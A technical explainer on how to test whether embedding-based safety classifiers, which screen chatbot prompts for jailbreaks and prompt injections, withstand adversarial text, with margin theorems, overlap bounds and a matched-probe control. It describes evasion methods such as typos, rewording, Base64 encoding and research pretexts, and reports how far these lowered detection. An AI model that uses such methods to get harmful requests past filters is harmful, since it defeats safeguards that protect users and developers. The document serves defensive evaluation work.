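# Controls for judging whether embedding-based safety classifiers are robust to adversarial text

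## What an embedding-based safety classifier is, and why its failures are hard to attribute

An embedding-based safety classifier is a filter that judges whether a text is harmful in two steps. A pretrained language model, the encoder, turns the text into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A second, usually much smaller model uses the vector to compute a score for harmfulness. Developers put these filters in front of chatbots to stop requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in a model's input to override its developer's instructions). Much of their appeal is speed. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter of this type that takes about 38 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 255 for Llama Guard 2, which runs a full language model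 as the judge.

People try to get past a filter by misspelling, rewording or encoding their text, or by giving it an innocent pretext. When an altered text gets through, the developer has to find out which part of the filter failed. There seems to be no standard published protocol for this, only a theorem, several studies from 2025 and 2026, and the ordinary rules of experimental design.

### From a prompt to a verdict

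Take the harmless prompt "How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?" and send it through the pipeline that Ahmed and colleagues describe. A preprocessor first looks for disguised text, such as Base64 (a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols), and decodes what it finds. The prompt then becomes a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder, a small model of 33 million parameters called bge-small-en-v1.5, produces one vector of 384 numbers for each token. If t₁ to tₙ are those vectors, pooling averages them into one:

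v = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

Normalisation divides v by its own length, u = v / ‖v‖, so that every embedding has length 1 and only its direction matters. A logistic regression, the simplest of the seven classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tried, then takes a weighted sum of the 384 coordinates and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1:

z = w·u + b,  p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The filter blocks the prompt if p reaches a threshold, by default 0.25, which corresponds to a z of about −1.10. If the carpet question gets a z of −4, its p is about 0.018 and the filter allows it.

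The system is h(f(x)), where x is the text, f is the encoder (with pooling and normalisation) and h is the classifier. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in the same form, with different letters. The classifier h receives only f(x), so if a harmful and a harmless text had exactly the same embedding, every possible h would give them the same score.

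### Which vector, and who trained the encoder

The embedding can be a sentence embedding, from a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) showed how much that training matters by measuring how well the closeness of two vectors agreed with human ratings of similarity on seven benchmarks. Averaging the token vectors of BERT, a standard language model of the time, gave a mean rank correlation (times 100) of 54.81. The vector of BERT's special first token, often used to summarize a sentence, gave 29.19. The base version of their model, which was trained on sentence pairs and averages token vectors by default, reached 74.89.

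Other classifiers use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the user's prompt. They usually take the vector at the last token, because in a model that works from left to right, only that vector is computed from the whole prompt. This takes little extra compute if the model is already running, but the reading then depends on one position, and David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typos are enough to disturb it.

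Developers can freeze the encoder or fine-tune it for the safety task. If they freeze it, they can compute the embeddings once, store them, and train any number of classifiers on identical inputs. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings as well as the classifier.

It is not clear whether frozen or fine-tuned encoders work better. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, paired each of four frozen encoders with several detectors and compared the best pairs with fine-tuned detectors. On their own test set, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on frozen embeddings missed 22% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.9% of other prompts. PromptGuard, a fine-tuned detector from Meta, missed 12% but flagged 20%. On ToxicChat, a public dataset, the same forest missed 81% and PromptGuard 19%, with 2% false alarms. The systems also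 differ in training data, so these results don't show whether freezing the encoder helps or hurts. Galinkin and Sablotny acknowledge this and propose a cleaner experiment, which is to freeze the BERT-based models, train only new top layers, and compare the result with training the whole model.

By contrast, *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that a BERT model that both extracted the features and learned the classification beat every combination that separated those steps. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Its fine-tuning pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart in the embedding space. After that, simply comparing distances to typical examples came within 0.30 percentage points of a trained classifier's accuracy on two benchmarks, though it trailed by 1.76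 points on a third. This kind of fine-tuning seems to make f do most of the separating of harmful from harmless prompts. If so, more of the failures would probably start in f too, but these results are on clean text and do not test that.

### Linear probes and two ways of keeping score

A linear probe, such as the formula for z above, is a classifier that scores an embedding by a weighted sum of its coordinates. It is usually fitted by logistic regression, and it divides the embedding space with a single flat cut. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study the inside of neural networks. If a flat cut through a layer's vectors separates two classes, the information that distinguishes them is easy to read from that layer. Reimers and Gurevych evaluated their encoder in a similar way, using a toolkit that fits a logistic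 regression to the embeddings and measures its accuracy. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the method and warns that it has serious limitations.

So the same logistic regression can be a product or a measuring tool. In robustness testing, it mainly serves as a matched probe, trained on the same embeddings as the classifier under test and evaluated on the same altered texts.

Comparing classifiers requires a measure. Suppose a classifier gives five harmful prompts the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless prompts the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

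AUROC is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. The five harmful and five harmless prompts here form 25 pairs. The three highest-scoring harmful prompts each score above all five harmless ones, the harmful prompt at 0.60 scores above four, and the one at 0.30 scores above three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the prompts and doesn't depend on a threshold.

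The true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmful texts the classifier catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts. Five harmless prompts are far too few to measure this, since flagging one of them already gives an FPR of 20%. The threshold therefore has to be just above 0.70, where the classifier flags no harmless prompts and catches three of the five harmful ones, or 60%. Even with a hundred harmless prompts, 1% is a single prompt, so a usable estimate needs many more than a hundred.

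If the harmless prompt at 0.70 scored 0.92 instead, AUROC would fall to 0.80 (20 of 25 pairs). The threshold would have to rise above 0.92, and TPR would fall from 60% to 20%. The effects on the two measures can also differ widely on real data. The typos that David and colleagues tested lowered a linear probe's TPR at 1% FPR by 12.0 percentage points but its AUROC by only 0.55 points. A filter that handles millions of mostly harmless prompts has to work at a low false-alarm rate, so TPR at 1% FPR is closer to what its users will experience.

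### An early grid of encoders and classifiers

Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, ran one of the first experiments to vary both parts of h(f(x)). They collected 467,057 distinct prompts from six public datasets, 23.5% of them malicious, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. Three encoders embedded every prompt: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (1,536 numbers per prompt), GTE-large (1,024) and MiniLM (384). On each set of embeddings they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The AUROC values were:

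| Classifier | OpenAI | GTE | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| XGBoost | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.731 | 0.730 |

A grid like this shows roughly how much each part contributes. Switching from logistic regression to random forest on the same embeddings adds 0.119 to 0.127, while switching from the worst encoder to the best with the same classifier adds 0.029 to 0.039. On these prompts, the choice of classifier mattered three or four times as much as the choice of encoder.

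I would be wrong to leave the figures at face value, however.

The tables give the best pair a precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and a recall (the share of malicious prompts it catches) of 0.867 each. A detector with those values could not have an AUROC below about 0.83. The lower AUROC in the tables is consistent with them if precision and recall are averages over both classes and the AUROC was computed from yes/no verdicts instead of graded scores. This is an inference from the tables that Ayub and Majumdar do not state. On that reading, the random forest on OpenAI embeddings caught about 56% of malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of benign ones, while logistic regression caught about 32% at nearly the same false-alarm rate. The forest's lead would then be real, but the AUROC values would understate how well all nine pairs rank the prompts.

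The grid also doesn't measure robustness. The malicious prompts are attacks on chatbots, but Ayub and Majumdar didn't alter any of them to get past the classifiers, and the test prompts are a random fifth of the same collections that supplied the training prompts. Before duplicates were removed, nearly 97% of the prompts came from one dataset. A random forest may do well on this split partly because the training set contains close variants of the test prompts, and it could lose that advantage once someone rewords them.

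### One number, three possible faults

Suppose a detector catches 92% of harmful prompts in their original form and 61% after someone has altered them. The 31-point drop could have quite different causes.

The classifier may have a poor boundary, so that the altered prompts are still separate from the harmless ones in the embedding space but fall on the wrong side of the line that h learned from clean text. Ahmed and colleagues report something like this for harmful requests inside a research or teaching pretext. Their best classifier caught none of 60 such requests at a threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03, with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. If that is right, the embeddings still separated the harmful requests from the harmless prompts, and only the threshold was wrong.

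The published scores do not support that explanation, though. Most of the 60 prompts supposedly scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 should have missed them. The highest harmless score was supposedly 0.027, yet the precision and recall given for the same classifier imply roughly 124 false alarms at a threshold of 0.25. The example illustrates a misplaced threshold but is poor evidence that this threshold was misplaced.

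A developer who finds that the classifier's decision boundary is poor should replace or retrain the classifier, or move the threshold. This takes little compute because the stored embeddings remain valid.

If the encoder no longer separates the classes, the same repair does not help. The altered harmful prompts lie among harmless ones, so any classifier that catches them will also flag their neighbours. Base64 text is probably an example. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, recall fell from 100% to 7% without the decoding step, which they attribute to encoded prompts resembling benign content in the embedding space. They may well be right, but showing this would require training a second classifier on the undecoded prompts, which they did not do. When the encoder is at fault, the developer needs a different encoder, further training of the current one, or a step that repairs the text before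 it is encoded. A new encoder means embedding all the training data again and fitting a new classifier to it. It can also slow the filter down, since the encoder accounts for 35 of the 38 milliseconds in *Reflex-Guard*.

The fault may also lie in the test instead of the detector. Rewording can take the harm out of a request, and a detector that then lets it through is correct. If 30 of 100 altered prompts have become harmless and the detector flags none of those, its 61 catches all come from the 70 prompts that are still harmful. Its catch rate is then 87%, and the fall from 92% is 5 points instead of 31. The remedy is to check the altered texts, discard or relabel those whose meaning changed, and leave the detector as it is. A developer who skips the check may spend weeks training a detector to flag harmless text.

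The faults can also occur together, and a score on altered text doesn't show how much of the loss each one caused. Sahoo and colleagues had this problem when they added noise directly to the embeddings. The AUROC of a logistic regression fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. They describe the noise as a rotation of about 1°, which fits one of their noise types, but their formula for random noise in 896 dimensions gives about 31°. They tested no other kind of classifier on the same noisy vectors, and they leave open whether the collapse is fundamental to embedding-based classifiers or specific to logistic regression.

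## How movement of the embedding limits the classifier that reads it

When someone alters a text, its embedding moves. For a linear probe, the size of that movement limits how much the score can change. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved two theorems on this basis. They tested the theorems on images, but the proofs assume almost nothing specific to images.

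### Two theorems from one inequality

Let x be a text, x′ an altered version of it, and d = f(x′) − f(x) the movement of the embedding. The length of d is the displacement. The probe's score is z = w·f(x) + b, and subtracting the old score from the new one cancels b:

z′ − z = w·d = ‖w‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement d and the weight vector w. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the score can change by at most ‖w‖ ‖d‖. This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and both theorems follow from it.

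The margin theorem is about a single text. Measure z from the threshold, so that the verdict flips when z changes sign. A flip takes a change of at least |z|, which is impossible while

‖d‖ < |z| / ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the normalised margin, the straight-line distance from the embedding to the probe's boundary. If even the worst allowed alteration moves the embedding by less than this, no allowed alteration can flip the verdict. With several classes, each has its own weight vector. Nern and colleagues then divide the gap between the winning score and a rival's score by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, and take the smallest result over all rivals. (They print ≤ where the formula above has <, but at exact equality the scores can tie.)

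The loss theorem is about an average over n texts. The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and it is high when a classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose an attacker picks, for each text xᵢ, the allowed alteration xᵢ′ that raises the loss most. The mean rise in loss is then at most

‖w‖ · C · (1/n) Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)‖

where the maximum runs over the allowed alterations of xᵢ. C is the loss's Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change when the score changes by 1. In logistic regression the loss on a harmful text is ln(1 + exp(−z)), whose slope is never steeper than 1, so C = 1. With several classes and the usual softmax cross-entropy loss, C is 2 and the length of the longest class weight vector replaces ‖w‖.

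That version covers only the texts in the sample. For new texts from the same source, the theorem adds C₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / (2n)), where C₂ is the largest possible loss, ρ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of texts in the sample. With C₂ = 1, ρ = 5% and n = 1,000, the added term is about 0.043.

Nern and colleagues define an encoder's adversarial sensitivity score as the mean of the worst displacements. The score requires no labels or trained classifier, so a developer can compute it while still choosing an encoder.

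The margin theorem is better than the loss bound for comparing classifiers on the same embeddings. Multiplying w and b by ten makes the loss bound ten times larger, even though the boundary at a threshold of zero, and therefore every verdict, stays the same.

Nern and colleagues point out that both theorems cover only linear classifiers. The same argument applies to any classifier whose score changes by at most some fixed K per unit of movement, with K in place of ‖w‖. Many small neural networks have such a K, though the values that are easy to compute tend to be far too large. A random forest has no such K, because its trees compare single coordinates with fixed cut-offs, and a tiny movement across a cut-off can change the vote.

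### The direction of the movement

Take a probe with ‖w‖ = 8 and a harmful text that scores 1.6 above the threshold. The boundary is 1.6 / 8 = 0.2 away. If embeddings have length 1, rotating one by an angle α moves it 2 sin(α/2) in a straight line, so a rotation of less than about 11.5° cannot flip the verdict. A rotation of 20° moves the embedding by 0.347, which is more than the margin. (The 20° is invented, though researchers have measured the rotations that real typos cause.)

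Whether the classification changes now depends on the cosine between the movement and w. If the cosine is −0.3, the score changes by 8 × 0.347 × (−0.3) = −0.83 and ends at 0.77, so the probe still detects the text. If the cosine is −0.7, the score changes by −1.94 and ends at −0.34, so the probe misses it. The score reaches zero at a cosine of about −0.58.

A random movement would almost never get there. In 384 dimensions, its cosine with w is typically about ±0.05, which changes this score by only 0.14. But an attacker who keeps the alterations that lower the score is not moving the embedding at random, and can change the classification with a displacement whose size would be harmless as noise. The loss bound is similarly loose, since it permits a rise of 2.78 for this text, whereas the actual rise at a cosine of −0.7 is 0.70.

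If every embedding moves by the same vector, every score changes by the same amount, so the ranking and AUROC stay the same. Moving the threshold by that amount restores the original classifications.

This makes one result from Sahoo and colleagues hard to understand. Besides random noise, they tried adding a single fixed vector to the embeddings and then rescaling them to length 1. They report that AUROC fell to roughly 0.46–0.52 for every kind of drift at its greatest strength. Rescaling may reorder some texts, but it seems unlikely to destroy the ranking. They may have computed AUROC from yes/no verdicts, since a uniform shift can push nearly all texts to the same side of the threshold. If so, the drop under the fixed vector would come from the threshold and would be little evidence about the embeddings.

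Displacement is also a poor measure for comparing encoders. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines how small changes to a query alter search rankings in CLIP, a family of models that embed text and images in a common space. Rankings became less stable as the query's embedding moved further, but the slope of that relationship varied substantially between models. Trivial edits to case and punctuation also changed the rankings far more than their small displacements would suggest. The study tested search rather than safety classification, but its results give reason not to set a single "safe" displacement for all encoders.

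### A list of edits instead of a ball

Nern and colleagues allow every change δ to the input with ‖δ‖ < ε. This suits images, where a pixel value can change by 0.01, but not text, because words are discrete. Their proofs use this set only to take the largest displacement of the embedding within it, so they would also work with any other set of changes, including a finite list of edited texts. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with a limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes, makes the same point about a closely related guarantee. It describes a first version for language, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, which guarantees that a classifier's verdict stays the same under up to a stated number of edits.

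If the list of edits is finite, a developer can embed every edited text and find the largest displacement exactly. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses a declared list of edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typos. It also requires a second list, of edits that change the meaning, such as negations, and measures the smallest displacement they cause. An encoder that maps every text to the same vector has zero displacement but is useless, so a low adversarial sensitivity score is good only if the encoder still responds to changes in meaning.

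*AdaptDel* (2025), which is about guarantees for text classifiers, defines the target as a verdict that stays the same for every text within r edits of the original. The number of such texts grows quickly with r. The question about candle wax and the carpet has 40 characters, so with 95 printable characters to choose from, there are 3,760 ways to replace one character and about 6.9 million ways to replace two. A developer can embed every text with one replacement but will probably only sample those with two. The largest displacement in a sample may be smaller than the true maximum, so the guarantee then covers only the sampled texts.

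### How tight the bounds were on images

Nern and colleagues used two image encoders that other researchers had trained to withstand small pixel changes, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet (both collections of labelled photographs). They froze the encoders, fitted linear classifiers for three other image datasets, and attacked the classifiers. They searched for changes that raised the classifier's loss in one run, and for changes that moved the embedding as far as possible in another.

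The loss bound held in all six combinations but was very loose, at 12 to 55 times the observed value. For the ImageNet encoder with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the rise in loss divided by the weight norm and C was 1.11. Its upper limit, the adversarial sensitivity score, was 15.7.

| Encoder → task | Scaled rise in loss | Sensitivity score | Robust | Meets the margin criterion |
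|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The robust share is the fraction of images that the classifier still got right under attack. Every image that met the margin criterion stayed correctly classified, as the theorem requires, but so did many others. In the ImageNet-to-CIFAR-10 case, a developer relying on the criterion would have judged nearly all the robust images vulnerable. These numbers come from a search of 20 steps per image, which can miss the worst case, so the measured sensitivity scores may be too low and the robust shares too high.

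The sensitivity score was more useful as a warning. For the ImageNet encoder, it rose from 1.27 on ImageNet to 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes), where robust accuracy was 0%. The warning applied only to frozen encoders. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose to 63.5%, and the score computed beforehand no longer applied to the encoder.

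Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found a similar dependence on the encoder. They trained linear probes on attacked images from two datasets. With an ordinary pretrained encoder, robust accuracy stayed below 5% on both. With encoders that had themselves been trained against attacks, it averaged 42% for one architecture and 46% for another. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary encoder destroys the information every classifier would need, because the comparison didn't include a non-linear classifier on the same frozen embeddings. The other five methods they compared all change the embeddings.

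### Overlap, the limit for every classifier

What no classifier can overcome is overlap between the classes, and a short derivation gives the exact limit. Let P be the distribution of embeddings of altered harmful texts and Q that of the harmless texts in the same test, with equal numbers of each. A classifier of any form flags the texts whose embeddings fall in some region R. It misses a share 1 − P(R) of the harmful texts and wrongly flags a share Q(R) of the harmless ones, so its error rate is

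½ [(1 − P(R)) + Q(R)] = ½ [1 − (P(R) − Q(R))]

The best classifier picks the region that makes P(R) − Q(R) as large as possible. That largest value is, by definition, the total variation distance between P and Q, written TV. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The least possible error is therefore

(1 − TV) / 2

Suppose an encoder produced only three different embeddings:

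| Embedding | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 60% |

The best classifier flags every text at A and no others. It misses 30% of harmful texts and flags 10% of harmless ones, for an average error of 20%. TV is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and (1 − 0.60) / 2 gives the same 20%. If the false positive rate is limited to 1%, the classifier can flag only one in ten of the texts at A, picked at random, and catches only 7% of the harmful texts. Moderate overlap can therefore make a filter miss most harmful texts when it has to keep false alarms rare.

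If a test consists of one harmful and one harmless text with identical embeddings, the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the lowest possible error is one half. In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao search for collisions, which are pairs of altered inputs that a fixed encoder maps to the same point. They use these collisions to derive a limit on every classifier trained on that encoder. The limit is looser when the search misses collisions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also sets a minimum on the error of any classifier under attack.

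The distance that embeddings move does not determine how much the harmful and harmless classes overlap. If an alteration applied one common rotation that turned every embedding, harmful or harmless, by 90°, each would move by 1.41, and a probe fitted to the original embeddings would probably be useless. The classes would still be exactly as separate as before, so a probe refitted to the altered texts could recover the lost accuracy. Conversely, if a harmful and a harmless text have embeddings only 0.01 apart, a movement of 0.01 can make them coincide.

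Total variation distance (TV) is hard to measure. In hundreds of dimensions, practically every text has its own embedding, so a sample looks perfectly separate even when the underlying distributions overlap. A trained classifier gives a lower bound on TV, because its true positive rate minus its false positive rate on new texts cannot exceed TV, apart from sampling error. A large difference between these rates therefore shows that the embeddings still separate the classes by at least that much, but a small difference could be due to the choice of classifier.

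### Using a second embedding to limit the change of meaning

The theorems do not require an alteration to preserve a text's meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a second encoder to limit changes in meaning. They count a paraphrase only if it moves this encoder's embedding of the text, the proxy embedding, by at most η. They then ask how far such a paraphrase can move the target embedding, which the classifier reads, towards the classifier's boundary.

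They model small rewordings of a text as a vector a and approximate both encoders by linear maps near that text. A rewording a then moves the proxy embedding by J_P a and the target embedding by J_M a. Real text has no such smooth directions, and they present this as a local approximation. Within it, define

λ* = max ‖J_M a‖² / ‖J_P a‖²

λ* is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the matrices A = J_Mᵀ J_M and B = J_Pᵀ J_P. The target embedding can move by at most η√λ*. If η√λ* is no more than γ, the distance to the boundary, the classifier's decision cannot flip. This is the margin theorem with the largest possible displacement calculated from the limit on change in meaning.

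Their exact result brings in the direction as well. With w scaled to length 1, let

Σ = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

√Σ is the furthest the target can move along w per unit of proxy movement. In the linear model, a paraphrase within the limit can flip the verdict if and only if

η√Σ > γ

The proof again uses Cauchy-Schwarz, but here the condition is exact because the attacker can choose a rewording that makes the inequality an equality.

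For example, suppose one unit of either of two independent kinds of rewording moves the proxy by 1. The first kind moves the target by 3 at right angles to w, and the second moves it by 0.5 along w. If the boundary is 0.2 away, displacement alone guarantees safety only up to η = 0.2 / 3 = 0.067, while the exact condition guarantees it up to η = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, six times as much.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found gaps of about this size in FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They tested 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly, using a Sentence-BERT model as the proxy. λ* was typically about 110 times Σ when they varied the tokens continuously, and about 30 times Σ when they used generated paraphrases. Because these are ratios of squared lengths, the worst movement was about 11 and 5 times as long, respectively, as the worst movement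 along w. A guarantee based on displacement alone would be too conservative by those factors.

The linear model is not a reliable guide to the size of change that an attack needs. Within the range of limits they tested, it implied that about 97% of sentences were open to a flip, whereas the generated paraphrases achieved one for about 39%. Part of the gap comes from the search, which kept at most 40 paraphrases per sentence. A flip proves that the classifier is vulnerable, but a failed search proves only that those particular paraphrases don't work. The model also errs in a consistent direction, since actual flips took a larger change than it predicted. (The paper elsewhere counts 184 sentences that flipped, almost all of them, which is hard to square with the 39% unless most flips lay outside the tested range.)

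γ/√Σ did better as a ranking. It separated sentences that flipped within a typical paraphrase distance from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.91. Its rank correlation with the smallest change that caused a flip was 0.58. It is unknown whether it would rank prompts to a safety filter equally well.

The method also depends on the proxy measuring meaning well. If the proxy shows no change for some rewording, the attacker can use that rewording without penalty, and the ratio behind λ* can become infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to B to keep the ratio finite, but this doesn't help determine whether a paraphrase has kept its intent. For example, a negation may barely move the proxy and still turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

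## The matched linear probe, step by step

The margin theorem covers linear classifiers, but the classifier in a real filter is often a random forest or a small neural network. When altered text gets past such a filter, the developer can compare the filter with a matched linear probe. If the probe catches texts that the filter misses, without raising more false alarms, the embeddings still separate those texts from harmless ones and the problem is in the classifier. If the probe misses them too, the cause may be earlier in the pipeline.

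Nobody seems to have published this control as a standalone method, but existing studies use parts of it. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder, varied only the linear classifier on top, and attributed the differences to where the boundary lies. As a side check in their study of typos, David and colleagues compared a linear probe with a small neural network on the same activations. The excess drop and the table of outcomes below come from ordinary experimental design, not from these papers.

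### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder, the pooling and the normalisation. Embed every text once and store the vectors. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) uses a frozen encoder to compare two ways of training a text classifier. Both train a single linear layer on the same vectors, so the encoder cannot explain a difference between them.

2. Train the candidate classifier and the probe on the same examples, with the same split into training, validation and test data. *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, gives a rival detector the same stored activations and the same split. Keep every perturbed version of a text on the same side of the split as the original.

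3. Tune both on clean validation data and make a similar effort for each. If the candidate gets 200 trial settings and the probe gets the defaults, the comparison partly measures tuning.

4. For each classifier, find the threshold that flags 1% of clean harmless validation texts, and keep it fixed. Then measure the false positive rate again on the clean test texts, because it may have shifted.

5. Score both classifiers on the same clean test texts and on the perturbed versions of those texts, harmful and harmless alike.

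6. Subtract:

drop = TPR on clean texts − TPR on perturbed texts

excess drop = candidate's drop − probe's drop

Step 5 includes the harmless texts even though TPR doesn't depend on them once the threshold is fixed. If a perturbation raises every score, a classifier can look robust when it has only started to flag nearly everything. The typos that David and colleagues tested raised some harmless scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, one harmless text in twenty gained at least 0.185, while one malicious text in twenty lost at least 0.49.

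Keeping the threshold fixed shows how a deployed filter would behave. David and colleagues instead reset the threshold for each condition so that 1% of the perturbed harmless texts were flagged. Moving the threshold therefore cannot undo the 12-point drop they measured. Both methods are useful, but a developer shouldn't subtract a drop measured with one from a drop measured with the other.

### A worked example

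Suppose the two classifiers get these (invented) results:

| | TPR, clean | TPR, perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate classifier | 92% | 61% | 31 points |
| Matched probe | 90% | 64% | 26 points |

The excess drop is 5 points. This is some evidence that the candidate has a weakness of its own, perhaps a boundary that bends too closely around the training texts. It is not much evidence. The same 5 points can be written as

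(92 − 90) + (64 − 61) = 2 + 3

so two of them come from the candidate's better score on clean text. Replacing the candidate with the probe would gain three points on perturbed texts and lose two on clean ones. With only a few hundred harmful texts, a difference of this size could also be chance, which is why it needs a confidence interval.

The second, simpler classifier lost 26 points, nearly as much as the candidate. Another classifier trained on the same clean embeddings might well have the same problem, so the developer should examine the encoder, the training data and the altered texts before working for weeks on the candidate.

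A developer can't conclude from the totals alone that the encoder caused 26 of the 31 points, because the two classifiers may have started missing different texts. Out of 100 harmful texts, the candidate newly misses 31 and the probe 26 (if neither catches any that it missed before), and the number they both newly miss could be anything from 0 to 26. If the misses hardly overlap, a rule that flags whatever either classifier flags would catch most of the perturbed texts, and its false positive rate would be at most the sum of theirs. The embeddings would then still separate most of the harmful texts from the harmless ones. The developer should therefore also count the shared misses.

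The side check by David and colleagues is the closest published example. At the last token of the user's message, typos lowered the linear probe's score by 12.0 points and that of a neural network with 100 hidden units by 12.5. The half-point difference is well within the variation between their test runs. They conclude that the drop depends on the position of the reading rather than the classifier's capacity.

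The two classifiers were not perfectly matched. David and colleagues standardised the probe's inputs but not the network's, and trained the probe for 1,000 passes through the data and the network for only 5. These differences could hide a real gap, though there is no particular reason to think they did.

The probe and the classifier had to read the same vector. A similar network that used every token in the message lost only 0.3 points to the same typos. Anyone who compared that network with the single-token probe would have credited the classifier with 11.7 points of robustness, most of which came from reading different vectors.

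### What each outcome allows

Before running the test, the developer should decide how large a drop counts as a fall. There are then four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion | Remaining alternative explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | These perturbations, at this strength, defeat neither classifier. | The attack was weak. Both scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference. The classifiers now flag harmless texts too. |
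| Both fall | The weakness is not peculiar to the candidate. | The encoder no longer separates the classes. The shared training data taught both the same fragile cues. Both have the same linear weakness. The perturbations removed the harm. |
| Only the candidate falls | The embeddings still separate the classes, and the candidate's boundary or threshold is at fault. | Someone built the attack against the candidate alone. The candidate was badly tuned. The probe holds only because it flags more harmless texts. |
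| Only the probe falls | The candidate uses information in the embeddings that the probe misses. | Someone built the attack against the probe. The probe was badly tuned. The candidate holds only because it flags more harmless texts. |

If a classifier still detects harmful texts after they are perturbed, with a false positive rate of 1% on perturbed harmless texts, that is stronger evidence than a failure would be, because another classifier might succeed where the first one failed. The result also depends on how the attacker chose the perturbations, since a search aimed at one classifier tends to find that classifier's weak points.

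### When both classifiers fall

The worked example belongs in the second row of the table, and it doesn't yet prove that the encoder is at fault.

The training set could also explain why both classifiers fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues, from experiments on images, that vulnerability is partly a property of the data. Some features predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change, and ordinary training rewards a classifier for using them. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may learn the same features. In safety data these could be telltale words, and *The Illusion of Intent* reports that linear probes of this kind depend heavily on them. The matched probe can't rule this out because it is designed to use the same training data. A developer who suspects the data could retrain both classifiers on a different dataset and see whether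 both still fail under attack.

The candidate may also be nearly linear. In the extreme case it is a logistic regression, like the one Sahoo and colleagues tested with noise, and its matched probe would be another logistic regression on the same vectors. The performance of both would collapse, so the excess drop would be about zero and the developer would learn nothing from the comparison. A nearly linear candidate therefore needs a non-linear control from the start.

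Finally, the perturbation may have shifted all the embeddings in a similar way, so that the classes are still separable but lie on the wrong side of both classifiers' boundaries. A probe refit on perturbed texts tests for this. When David and colleagues added perturbed texts to the training data, their probe recovered most of its lost performance, so in their case both classifiers had failed on embeddings that still held much of the information needed to separate the classes.

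### Why the probe is linear

A linear probe on 384-dimensional embeddings has only 385 parameters (384 weights and one constant). A neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 38,601 parameters on the same embeddings, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in the training set. If the linear probe still separates the perturbed texts, the separation is easy to find.

The linear probe also has a known margin, which is the distance from a text's embedding to the decision boundary. The developer can compare this margin with how far the perturbation moved the embedding to see which texts the perturbation could not have flipped. The distance to the boundary is hard to compute for a forest or a network.

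The third reason is that the fit is convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. With some regularisation (a penalty on large weights), there is exactly one best solution, so two developers with the same data and settings should end up with the same probe.

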